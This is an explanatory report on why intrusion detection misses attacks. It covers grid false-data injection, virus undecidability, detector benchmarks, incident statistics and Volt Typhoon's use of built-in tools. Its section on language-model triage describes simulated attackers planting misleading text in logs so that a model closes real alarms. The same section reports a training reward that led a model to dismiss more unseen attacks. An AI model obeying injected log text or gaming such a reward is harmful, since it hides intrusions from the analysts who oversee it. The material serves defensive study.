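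Such an attack is hard to carry out. The attacker needs to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in control centers. They also have to alter readings from meters that may be behind locked doors. Liu, Ning and Reiter used a simplified, linear model of the grid and acknowledged that experienced operators might notice something odd. El Mrabet and Ranganathan (2026), in *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*, report that false readings based on the simplified model are more likely to fail the check because real grids behave nonlinearly. An attacker who knew the operators' current estimate could get around this, but that estimate would be difficult to obtain.

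The error check also discards information that another detector could use. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) studied attacks that use machine learning to imitate a grid's past readings. Real meters have random errors that the software could not predict, so the false readings fitted the grid model more closely than real ones do. The standard check flags only mismatches that are too large, and it caught at most 5% of these attacks in simulations. A check that also flagged mismatches that were too small caught up to 99%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

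That is a large gain from data the operators already had, and it shows that passing one detector doesn't make an attack undetectable. But the 99% applies to three existing attack methods. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who know about the new check and adapt to it.

A more dependable remedy is to protect some of the meters so that nobody can alter their readings. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, proved that this rules out undetectable false readings about a given part of the grid if and only if the protected meters alone are enough to work out that part's condition. Any false picture of that part would then conflict with at least one protected meter's reading.

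Full protection requires at least as many secure meters as there are unknown quantities, which can mean several hundred in a large grid. Bi and Zhang therefore looked for the smallest set of meters that would protect the most important parts first. Finding the exact minimum can take a very long time, but their approximate method handled a test grid with 300 connection points in seconds. Large false readings can no longer be perfectly consistent with those from the protected meters. But protected meters still have ordinary measurement errors, so a false reading small enough to pass as one of these may go unnoticed.

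### Viruses and perfect detection

Detection fails in the grid and in Ruth's office because the evidence doesn't contain enough information. It can also fail when the evidence is complete. A virus scanner can read every instruction in a program, but no general method can correctly decide whether any given program is a virus.

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can spread by inserting a copy of itself, sometimes in changed form, into other programs. He proved that detecting viruses is undecidable, meaning no procedure can give the right answer for every program. If a perfect procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran it on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The prediction would be wrong, so the procedure could not be perfect.

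Cohen argued that watching what programs do doesn't remove the difficulty. A virus uses the same system services as other programs, so a detector has to tell legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. By his definition, even a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, is a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. A rule against programs that modify other programs would stop many viruses, but it would also stop programmers from working.

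The theorem rules out a virus detector that always finishes and is always right. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains that it still allows one that is right nearly all the time, or one that never misses a virus but sometimes flags a harmless program. Cohen wrote that any particular virus can be detected by some method, though any particular method can also be defeated by some virus. He suggested accepting both missed viruses and false alarms to catch a large number of viruses.

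Evans also points out that the proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers are finite, so a scanner could in principle get around the theorem by examining every state a program might reach, but even a tiny machine has far too many states for this to be practical.

Another option is to limit what a suspicious program can do instead of trying to classify it. A computer can run the program on temporary copies of files and discard the changes afterwards. More selective controls can allow some changes and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that watches programs and stops harmful behavior couldn't be perfect. This need not contradict Cohen, who wanted to identify exactly which programs and inputs would lead to an infection, while Evans means stopping forbidden actions as a program attempts them. That requires a precise definition of what to forbid, which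 Evans considers the hard part.

Undecidability is therefore a weak excuse for a detector that performs badly. The theorem guarantees that for any given scanner, some program will fool it, but it doesn't estimate how often real attackers will use such a program. It also doesn't apply directly to Ruth's intruder, who runs no malicious program. Experiments are needed to measure how often practical detectors miss attacks.

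## What controlled tests of detectors found

In a controlled test, the testers plant the attacks, so they can count the ones a detector misses. They also have to supply the harmless activity around the attacks, and what they choose affects the detector's score too.

### Early tests

Lincoln Laboratory ran the most ambitious early test in the late 1990s for DARPA, the US military's research agency. It simulated a network, generated traffic modelled on that of an Air Force base and a research institute, and inserted attacks. The test was one of the three evaluations Axelsson reviewed. Even the best detector's detection rate varied between about 20% and 90%.

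Detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms didn't rise, but Axelsson was suspicious of this result. The attacks had changed between training and testing while the background traffic had not, so a detector that defined normal traffic far too narrowly could still have done well. He couldn't check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

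In 1999, Christina Warrender and colleagues tested several detection methods on more realistic data. They had recorded the requests that nine privileged Unix programs made to the operating system, mostly on machines in everyday use. One result nearly matched Axelsson's requirement of a 70% detection rate with one false alarm per 100,000 events. Axelsson warned against generalizing from this result because it depended on one way of selecting the data.

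### Why good benchmark results disappoint

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors with good test results, but few operators of large networks used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is best at recognizing things that resemble examples it has already seen. An online shop's recommendation system, for example, has records of what similar customers bought. An anomaly detector trained only on normal traffic has no examples of attacks. To recognize them, it needs training data that covers everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the title.

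Real networks are not closed in this sense. The amount of traffic, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change greatly within hours even when nothing is wrong. Mistakes also do far more harm than a bad book recommendation. Even when a detector correctly reports something unusual, an analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack or, say, a new backup system. Sommer and Paxson called this last problem the semantic gap.

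They also criticized the tests for still relying on the DARPA data and a dataset derived from it, both about ten years old. They argued that a good score wasn't enough unless the researchers also understood what the detector had learned.

Canale (2026) trained a classifier to tell malicious Windows programs from harmless ones and reported the results in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.92% of the malicious programs. But when it was given harmless programs built with a set of programming tools absent from its training data, it rated 18% of them as almost certainly malicious. The classifier had partly learned to recognize the tools used to build a program, which happened to separate malicious programs from harmless ones in the original test.

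### Judging one command at a time

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow target. One such target is the misuse of built-in Windows tools, a form of "living off the land" in which intruders use the same programs as administrators. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 7,049 commands for these tools, 436 of them malicious. The detector classified 99.43% of a validation set correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would have scored about 93.8%, and one older detector in the comparison scored 93.83%.

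The validation and test sets each held about 1,060 commands, so an accuracy of 99.43% means six mistakes. If all six were false alarms, the detector would flag about 0.6% of harmless commands. Canale's study includes a simulated company whose 200 employees start about 37,000 programs a day. At that rate and volume, analysts would receive about 220 false alarms a day.

Shoeb and colleagues also report a stricter setting, which catches 81.8% of malicious commands and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. That would still produce 37 false alarms a day, or about 1,100 a month. If an intruder ran ten malicious commands that month, the detector would add about eight true alarms. The 0.1% is also uncertain, because it corresponds to a single false alarm among the roughly 990 harmless commands in the validation set. A detector with three times that false-alarm rate could easily have produced the same result.

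A harder test used 50 commands from published reports on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, and 50 harmless commands that used the same tools. SENTINEL caught 94% of the malicious ones. BERT, a general-purpose language model, had been 99.29% accurate on the validation set but caught only 58%. A simple model based on word frequencies had been 98.72% accurate on that set but caught 50%.

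The published accuracy figures imply that each of the three detectors flagged five of the 50 harmless commands, a false alarm rate of 10%. That is a hundred times the rate at SENTINEL's strict setting. The comparison is rough because the settings differ, but much of the gap is probably because these harmless commands were harder to tell from attacks. The test used only 50 harmless and 50 malicious commands, and Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that about a quarter of the malicious ones resembled training examples.

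*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's detector for misused built-in tools. Deliberately loose rules first reduce about six billion records a day to about 2,000, which go to a classifier. The classifier flags fewer than one a day on average, and after software merges duplicates, analysts receive about one ticket a week.

If a filter passes 2,000 records a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce two false alarms a day. The rate could be higher, though, because the records that pass the filter are the ones that look most like attacks. At 10%, the rate in the harder SENTINEL test, there would be about 200 false alarms a day.

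One ticket a week is a manageable workload, but it doesn't show how many attacks the detector misses. Momeni and colleagues set the classifier's threshold partly to produce a chosen number of tickets. They also built their test set from a year of past investigation tickets, which would not include attacks that nobody noticed.

They also tested a detector that looks for commands that give an outsider control of a machine. On a year of logs, a version retrained daily on analysts' verdicts found 53 true cases and raised 30 false alarms, while a version that was never retrained found 43 and raised 107. Retraining helped, but this trial has the same problem as the earlier one, because the number of cases that both versions missed is unknown.

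*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports a precision of 80.1% for an AI detector, based on 1,088 alarms that customers at 208 organizations graded. That is well above Axelsson's minimum of 50%, but customers can grade only the alarms they receive, so their feedback doesn't measure how many attacks the detector missed.

Some published results can't be used to estimate the workload a detector would create. *SCADE* (Vinay and Mangal, 2024) reports a "Signal-to-Noise Ratio (SNR) of 100%" for a detector of unusual commands in Microsoft's data centers, after one exercise with simulated attackers. It doesn't give the number of attacks or a false alarm rate, so a buyer couldn't estimate how many alarms to expect or how many attacks the detector would miss.

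### Combining weak signals about one person

A single command or login often provides too little evidence to tell whether it is part of an attack, so Canale tested whether detectors do better when they combine several weak signals about the same person, device or service.

He built a simulated company with 200 employees, 343 staff devices and 35 kinds of log, which record 415,040 events a day. He inserted 26 types of attack and labelled every event that belonged to one. He also added harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. The main comparison averages ten runs, each covering 36 simulated hours, and the study has 56 experiments in all. Because analysts can read only a limited number of alarms, his main score is the share of attacks a detector finds while raising no more than ten false alarms a day.

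His behavioral detector is an anomaly detector with a separate baseline for each person, device and service. By itself, it found 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When held to the limit of ten false alarms a day, it found 7%.

The combined detector takes these behavioral signals, adds signals from fixed rules, and keeps a running risk score between 0 and 1 for each identity. Every new signal has a weight, and the score changes as follows:

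new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

The detector gives less weight to rules that go off often. The version that worked better divides a signal's original score by 1 + f/10, where f is how many times a day the rule goes off. Risk halves every six hours. An alarm normally requires a risk of at least 0.7 and either two different signals or one strong one.

Suppose an intruder uses Ruth's account from an unfamiliar machine and opens a kind of file she has never used. Each action sets off a rule with a score of 0.6. If each rule goes off twice a day across the company, each signal has a weight of 0.5, and together they raise Ruth's risk to 0.75, enough for an alarm. If each rule goes off 90 times a day, each weight drops to 0.06 and the combined risk is about 0.12. If the intruder does only what Ruth normally does, from a machine she normally uses, there may be no signals to combine.

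| Detector | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behavioral detector alone | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Fixed rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Signals combined per identity, mild discount for frequent rules | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Signals combined per identity, strong discount | 62% | 30 | 49% |
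| The same, using rules with exceptions | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with risk also spreading to linked identities | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The combined detector also had the fixed rules to work with, so the increase from 7% to 49% doesn't isolate the effect of combining signals. A fairer comparison keeps the signals the same and changes only how the detector combines them. It found 10% of attacks within the limit with the mild discount and 49% with the strong discount. Compared with rules that a security team has already tuned, combining signals gained 11 to 19 percentage points.

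In the last row of the table, a signal about Ruth's laptop also raises Ruth's own risk score. Spreading risk this way helped most with attacks that crossed several parts of the company's systems. When Canale removed only the spreading and kept the same signals, the share of these attacks found with at most ten false alarms a day fell from 81% to 62%. For attacks confined to one part, the share fell from 66% to 63%.

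The score also depends on choosing the best alarm threshold after seeing which events were attacks. A real team can't do that. When Canale set the thresholds on three runs and tested them on seven others, the combined detectors with tuned rules still found almost the same share of attacks, but they raised more than ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven test runs.

Giving frequent signals less weight can make a detector miss attacks. In a separate experiment with attacks that used new malicious programs, the combined detector found 70% of the attacks when employees installed no other new software. It found 5% when they installed 300 new harmless programs a day, because new programs had become so common that a program's first appearance hardly counted as evidence.

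The detectors that worked within the limit also missed every case of three attack types that copied unusually large amounts of data, each visible in only one log. Canale then added a check on how much data each account or connection normally moves at each hour of the day, and the combined detector found 29 of the 39 cases. When the check ignored the time of day, it missed 12 of the 14 cases of copying between sites, because nightly backups made large transfers look normal. These attacks had left usable evidence, but nobody had written a check for it. Canale designed the check after seeing the failures, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle an attack nobody anticipated.

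Another of his experiments better shows how detectors handle unexpected attacks. He wrote 16 attack types before he finalized the rules and ten afterwards. The detector in the last row of the table found 97% of attacks of the earlier types and 30% of the later ones. With tuned rules alone, the detection rate fell from 85% to 22%. Part of the drop may be because the later attacks were harder to detect, since they include all three of the data-copying attacks that the detectors missed. Even so, a company that tests its monitoring only against attacks it has prepared for will probably overestimate how well it works.

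### What a language model adds to triage

Canale next used language models to sort alarms, which is an analyst's first job. The model received each alarm from the combined detector, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background on the people involved. If the model classified an alarm as harmless with at least 70% confidence, the system closed the alarm.

In a two-day simulation, the detector caught 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. Filtering the alarms with Google's Gemini 4 cut false alarms to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alarm for 12 of the 39 detected attacks. A smaller Gemini model cut false alarms to 2.7 a day and closed every alarm for 17 of those attacks. The share of all attacks that reached an analyst fell from 53% to 37% with Gemini 4 and to 30% with the smaller model, a loss that a manager would miss by looking only at the number of alarms.

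Canale also simulated attackers who could write misleading text in some of the logged fields, see the model's verdict and try again. Among attacks that the smaller model had not already dismissed, the attackers got it to close the alarms for 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight. With Gemini 4, they succeeded for 17% on the first attempt, and three more attempts didn't raise that share. A stricter rule about which alarms a model could close cut the attackers' success rate from 56% to 30% for the smaller model and from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4.

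Training a model to sort security alarms can make it miss more attacks of types it has not seen. Canale gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alarm and half a point for sending a real attack to an analyst, and deducted 1 point for closing a real attack. Sending a false alarm to an analyst scored nothing. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, closing it scores 1 − 2p points on average and sending it on scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alarms about attack types it had not seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% of them, depending on the training run. Canale thinks the reward may be the cause but could not confirm it.

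His final system gives the model less authority. It sends the highest-risk alarms straight to analysts, and the model can close others only if it is at least 90% confident. The system also uses the better detector, which spreads risk between linked identities. Over three two-day simulations, the detector found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the other 25 detected attacks.

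The language model closed some alarms about real attacks, but each of those attacks had set off another alarm that stayed open. Simulated attackers also used misleading text to try to hide seven attacks from the system, and failed each time. In three new simulations, however, the model lost four attacks. Because the model only closes alarms, it also can't recover an attack that never raised one. The full system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on and 17% of the others.

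### From the simulation to a real network

Canale's simulated employees are much more alike than real ones. He measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone is equally active and approaches 1 when a few people account for nearly all the activity. It was 0.05 for his employees and between 0.25 and 0.70 in his comparison datasets. When he made the employees more varied, the ranking of the detectors stayed the same. But the simulation also records everything, including which device belongs to which person, and few companies have records that complete.

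He then tried the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include 169 labelled cases of testers acting as intruders. The behavioral detector found 37% of the cases but raised about 32,000 false alarms a day. Combining the signals for each identity cut the alarms to about three a day but found none of the cases. A version with an added machine-learning signal raised one correct alarm, which covered 19 cases, with 7.5 false alarms a day.

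The laboratory's data contain only one kind of log and no record of who owns which device, so the combined detector had little evidence to combine. Its failure shows that the gains in the simulation depend on having several independent sources of evidence, and it might do better at a company with fuller records. The testers' logins also looked like the millions of times a legitimate user logs in to a machine for the first time.

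The attacks planted in these tests seldom change in response to the detector. Shoeb and colleagues disguised commands in eight fixed ways, and the attackers in Canale's simulation adapted only the text meant for the language model. A real intruder can change the attack itself after a failure, so detection rates from these tests are probably higher than they would be against a determined intruder.

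The simulated company also faces about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would expect. At that rate, the detector that combines signals and uses tuned rules finds about 22 attacks a day and raises 11 false alarms. If there were one attack a month and the same amount of harmless activity, it would find an attack about every seven weeks and raise more than 500 false alarms in between.

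## What incident statistics and analyst surveys show

Statistics on real incidents cover intruders who change their methods when something fails, which seldom happens in planted attacks. But the statistics leave out intrusions that went unnoticed, and nobody knows how many there were.

### Who finds intruders, and how quickly

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) summarizes the firm's 2025 intrusion investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders, such as the police or a security company, told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the other 14%, usually with a ransom note.

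The median dwell time was 14 days overall, nine when the victim found the intruder and 25 when the news came from outside.

| Year | Share found by the victim | Median days, all cases | Median days, found by the victim | Median days, external notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47% | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2017 | 62% | 101 | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2020 | 59% | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2022 | 37% | 16 | 13 | 19 |
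| 2024 | 43% | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 52% | 14 | 9 | 25 |

The median duration of discovered intrusions is now about a tenth of what it was in 2015. Most of the drop occurred by 2020, and the median has stayed between 10 and 16 days since 2022.

It is less clear that victims have become better at finding intruders without help. The share who did so rose from 43% to 52%. In *M-Trends 2026*, a post announcing the figures, Kutscher (2026) takes this rise as a sign that organizations are improving their internal visibility. But the share was already 62% in 2017 and has fluctuated since without a steady trend.

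### How much a three-day rise means

Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in a year, which may be chance. Its published percentages fit a total of about 412 investigations. With that many cases, the median could easily have been anywhere from about 10 to 20 days, depending on which victims called. The regional figures are even less certain. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, where the percentages fit only 51 cases, the median rose from 6 days to 15. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it fell from 27 to 20.

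Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. The median dwell time was 122 days for each. Espionage groups also made up 16% of the attack groups Mandiant encountered, up from 8% the year before.

The breakdown partly supports this explanation. Cases that victims found themselves became slightly shorter, so the increase came from cases that others reported to them. But the growth was in intrusions lasting between a week and six months. The share lasting more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%, so very old cases did not cause the rise. The growth was also small enough that chance could account for much of it.

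A median also doesn't show how long the worst cases last. If each of Mandiant's cases lasted roughly as long as the middle of its published range, the mean would be around 100 days. The 393 days for intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, the stealthy malware described earlier, is a mean, so it can't be compared directly with the 122-day medians. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports a widely quoted mean of 247 days from IBM's annual study. That figure covers both finding and containing a breach, and IBM studied different organizations, so it doesn't contradict Mandiant's median of 14 days.

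### Counting only the intrusions that someone finds

Because dwell time covers only discovered intrusions, it can rise when detection improves and fall when detection gets worse.

Suppose nine companies each discover one intrusion in a year, after the intruders have been inside for 1, 3, 5, 8, 11, 15, 30, 60 and 120 days. The median is 11 days. The next year, the companies discover nine more intrusions of the same lengths, but they also start searching their old records and find four intruders who have been inside for over a year. The median rises to 30 days, even though detection has improved. If instead the intruders found after 60 and 120 days had been more careful and nobody had found them, the median would have fallen to 8 days.

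The share of intrusions that victims detect on their own has the same problem. Victims detected roughly 214 of about 412 known cases. If another 400 victims never learned of their intruders, the true share would be about 26% instead of 52%. Nobody knows how many intrusions go undiscovered, but they probably include a disproportionate number of clean attacks.

Attackers who announce themselves also distort the dwell-time figures. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, after a median of five days. Those intrusions were short because the attackers had finished, not because the victims' monitoring detected them. If ransomware gangs worked twice as fast, dwell time would fall even if no company improved its monitoring.

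Investigators date an intrusion from the earliest evidence they can find, so it can look shorter than it was if early records are missing and no other trace survives. Many companies delete logs after 90 days, and Mandiant says that detailed records from security software on individual machines often last only 7 to 30 days.

Mandiant's clients aren't a random sample of victims either. They suspected or knew of an intrusion, wanted outside help and could pay for it. Companies that found an intruder and handled it on their own are missing from the data, which could make victims look worse at detection than they are. Mandiant also sells security services, and its advice includes hunting for hidden intruders and hiring specialists to simulate attacks. This is a reason to be cautious about its explanations, especially when chance would explain the same numbers, but not to reject its counts.

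### What a larger dataset adds

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 through October 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed data breaches, in 145 countries. Almost a hundred organizations contributed cases, including, according to Verizon, police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers.

The two datasets show fairly similar patterns in how intruders get in. Attackers exploited software vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's dataset and 32% of the Mandiant cases with a known entry route. They got in with stolen or abused credentials in 13% of the Verizon breaches and 9% of those Mandiant cases, and both credential shares were lower than the year before.

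These figures cover only the first step of an intrusion, so the decline doesn't show that intruders have stopped using valid accounts. An intruder who enters through a software flaw can steal passwords afterwards. Mandiant also counts voice phishing separately, in which a caller tricks someone into handing over access. Voice phishing accounted for 11% of its cases and often gives the intruder a working login.

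Ransomware appears in 48% of Verizon's breaches but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap. Part of it may arise because Verizon's percentage covers only breaches, while Mandiant's covers all its investigations. The contributors probably matter too. Insurers and police are likely to hear about ransomware because victims make claims and report crimes, whereas a victim of espionage may do neither.

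Reporting also appears to affect Verizon's comparison of industries. In healthcare, 1,438 of 1,492 incidents were confirmed breaches (96%), compared with 1,300 of 3,809 in finance (34%). It is more likely that the two industries report different kinds of incident than that attackers succeed almost three times as often against hospitals as against banks. Verizon warns that reporting rules affect such comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals in its charts account only for chance, not for cases that never reach a contributor.

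Verizon's breach count is especially likely to miss clean attacks, because it includes an incident only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized person. If Ruth's intruder copied bank details and the company deleted the logs before anyone looked, investigators might never be able to confirm the theft. Misuse of legitimate privileges makes up 3% of Verizon's breaches, which could mean either that insiders rarely abuse their access or that employers rarely notice when they do.

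### Why the long intrusions stayed quiet

In the BRICKSTORM cases, a group that Mandiant suspects of links to China installed the malware on appliances that can't run the usual security software, so telemetry was missing from the start. The group then collected valid passwords and used them to move around the network as if it were an administrator. Better records from the appliances might have exposed the installation, but they would have helped less in detecting what followed.

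Existing records can also be of little use. At one of Mandiant's clients, all traffic to the cloud from a compromised part of the network appeared in the logs under a single address, so investigators could not pick out the traffic from the machines they knew were compromised. In a ransomware case, the attackers encrypted the network logs along with the servers, which made it much harder to work out what data they had stolen.

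Workers hired under false identities are a much purer example of activity that looks normal. Mandiant found that several North Korean IT workers had gone undetected for more than a year. The employer gives such a worker an account and assigns him tasks, so his logins are valid and much of what he does is the job he was hired for. The false information is in his personnel file, and collecting more login records won't correct it.

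An impostor may be even harder to detect than Ruth's intruder, because all the activity on his account is his own. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for the account from his behavior, starting on his first day. It could still flag him if he suddenly copied far more data than before, but not if he just kept working and collecting his salary.

Malicious insiders accounted for 6% of the cases in which Mandiant could identify how the intrusion began, and most of them were North Korean IT workers. The figure covers only known cases, and it is hard to say how many other malicious insiders are still employed.

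The 122-day median for espionage reflects several causes. Mandiant describes spies who used tools already on the victim's systems, removed traces of their work and operated from devices without sensors. The median therefore can't show how much time a company would save by adding sensors or by checking identities more carefully.

Ignored warnings are a separate problem, and one company's experience suggests that attention to them can make a large difference. A group that spreads tampered copies of popular software infected one of the company's computers and passed its access to a ransomware gang, which stole a large amount of customer data and then encrypted the company's systems. While Mandiant was helping the company recover, someone there ran another tampered program, and the same group let in a second gang. This time the security team stopped the intruders within two hours.

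Mandiant credits the team's heightened vigilance. The comparison is imperfect because the gangs were different and outside investigators were already involved the second time. Even the second time, the team reacted to what the gang did on the network, not to the tampered program that let it in.

Teams may also have more time to react than the 22-second median for handing over access, because the handover is often automatic and the second group may not use its access until later. In one case from 2025, the handover came about 70 minutes after the infection, and the second group began working by hand about 45 minutes later. A team that investigated the first alarm within 90 minutes could have removed the malware before the second group started using it.

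### What analysts report about their alarms

Mandiant says that security teams are regularly overwhelmed, and that alarms sometimes pile up until analysts close them in bulk without proper analysis. It gives no figure for how often this happens.

Surveys give figures, but these rest on analysts' own estimates. Vectra AI, which sells detection software, surveyed 2,000 analysts for its *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023). The analysts reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alarms a day and could not deal with 67% of them. They considered 83% of alarms false and not worth their time.

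If those figures are right, unread alarms could matter as much as detector quality. If a detector raises one alarm for 70% of attacks, and analysts read a random third of all alarms, they would see alarms for about 23% of attacks. Analysts don't choose at random, so the real share depends on how well they and their software set priorities. A clean attack that sets off only a minor alarm would probably get low priority.

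The survey's numbers can't all be taken literally, however. If 83% of 4,484 daily alarms are false, about 760 a day are real. Few organizations face enough attacks to produce that many, even if each attack sets off several alarms. The respondents probably counted any alarm worth a look as real, so the remaining 17% doesn't measure precision in Axelsson's sense.

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) looked more closely at what analysts mean by a false alarm. They surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centers, the teams that monitor alarms, and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that false alarms were common, but attributed most of them to what the study calls benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects the activity it was set to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation.

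The alarm about Ruth's new laptop is a benign trigger. The laptop is unfamiliar, so a more sensitive or more accurate check for unfamiliar devices would still flag it. With a record that the IT department issued it to her that morning, an analyst could dismiss the alarm. The study is too small to estimate how common such alarms are across the industry, but it suggests that some of the work is connecting alarms to facts the company already has.

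Analysts' complaints about volume are also consistent with Layman and Roden's experiment, in which false alarms mainly slowed people down. But neither the experiment nor the surveys can show how many attacks raised no alarm. In Vectra's survey, 71% of analysts said their organization might have been compromised without their knowing it. That worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

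## Case reports of intruders who used built-in tools

Investigators who find an intrusion that raised no alarm can often work out how it stayed hidden. Many of the best-documented cases involve living off the land, which means using tools already installed on the victim's computers.

### Why the records look right

Suppose a system administrator, Omar, uses programs that come with Windows to list the machines on his company's network, start software on them remotely, and copy the database of staff accounts before he replaces a server. An intruder who takes over Omar's account wants to do many of the same things and can use the same programs. The log will then contain a genuine Microsoft program, run by an account that has permission to run it.

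When intruders use built-in tools, a signature detector has no malicious file to match. The main official guide to the problem is *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) and its partners in the US and four allied countries. It points out that built-in tools have trusted attributes, such as digital signatures, which can mislead defenders into thinking the tools are safe for all users. Makers of security software may assume the same. Some administrators also ask for settings that exempt their tools because they worry that the security software will block them.

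The agencies therefore advise defenders to look at the context of an action as well as the tool. A typical office worker never opens a command window, so defenders have reason to investigate when Ruth's account opens one, even though Omar's does so every day. Accounts that control a whole Windows network should log in only to domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's passwords, so a login by such an account on a claims handler's laptop is suspicious. Omar's logins should also fall within his shifts and outside his holidays. The order of events can also help, because there is rarely a good reason for a word processor to start a scripting tool, even though both are ordinary programs.

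An intruder can imitate some of this context more easily than the rest. Anyone with Omar's password can log in during his usual hours. Working from his machine is harder, especially if the company allows administrative work only from a few dedicated computers. Omar's reasons for doing the work may be the hardest to imitate. If the company keeps a list of planned server replacements, copying the account database on a day when none is planned is suspicious, even during his usual hours.

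An alarm's usefulness also depends on how often honest staff do the same thing. Suppose Omar's team copies the account database four times a year, and an intruder copies it three times in four years. An alarm on every copy would go off 19 times in those four years, and about 16% of the alarms would be real. That is one alarm every eleven weeks, which is few enough to check. But if the team starts programs on other machines 200 times a day, three such actions by an intruder would be among almost 300,000 over the same period, and an alarm on each one would be useless.

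### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft (2023) disclosed a campaign by Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state-sponsored group whose commands appeared in the SENTINEL test. It said the group had targeted organizations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States since mid-2021. The victims included communications companies, utilities, transport and shipping organizations, government bodies and educational institutions.

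CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies in four allied countries published a joint advisory at the same time. In its announcement, CISA explained that using built-in tools let the group blend in with routine Windows activity, avoid security software that reacts to newly installed programs, and limit how much of its activity default logging captured.

Microsoft's analysts found the group's code while investigating an intrusion at a US port, according to New York Times reporting quoted in OODA Loop's *Microsoft, CISA, NSA, FBI, and the Five Eyes* (2023). They traced the code and found other affected networks, including some in Guam's telecommunications sector. Guam hosts large American bases that would support any US military response to a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

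A second joint advisory, CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (February 2024), confirmed intrusions at multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The US agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical operations, because its targets and behavior didn't fit ordinary espionage. China denies involvement.

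The US agencies also reported indications that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Access would therefore have begun by early 2019, at least two years earlier than Microsoft first estimated. Because the finding covers only some victims, it is better evidence of how long such an intrusion can last than of how long one usually lasts.

The advisory gives several reasons why these intrusions were hard to notice. Before breaking in, the group studied each organization's network, security measures, IT staff and usual user behavior. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to set off alarms. It connected through hijacked routers in homes and small offices and selectively deleted logs.

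Once the group had valid accounts, it did very little besides exploring the network and maintaining its access. At one victim, it probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years. At another, it took two copies in nine months. The database contains scrambled passwords, which the group could try to unscramble on its own computers. Each new copy helped it keep up with password changes. An intruder who only wants to keep a working login until a crisis can go years while transferring almost no data.

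US authorities later disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its connections, but this did not stop the group for long. In October 2026, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on research that traced a three-year operation against government, defense and critical infrastructure networks. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes a system of rapidly rotating hijacked devices that the group used to infiltrate hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. Because the devices change so quickly, a list of known bad addresses soon goes out of date. A company that compares each login with the places where that employee normally connects could still notice an unusual location, at least if the employee doesn't travel much.

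### The utility in Littleton

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Department serves two towns northwest of Boston. It has no power plants and isn't part of the bulk electricity system. On a Friday in November 2023, its general manager, Nick Lawler, took a call from a man who said he was from the FBI and told him the utility was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon.

Lawler told the American Public Power Association, a trade body for community-owned utilities, that the call sounded like a scam. The caller even wanted him to click a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler phoned the FBI's local office and was still unconvinced, but on Monday several federal agents turned up at his office.

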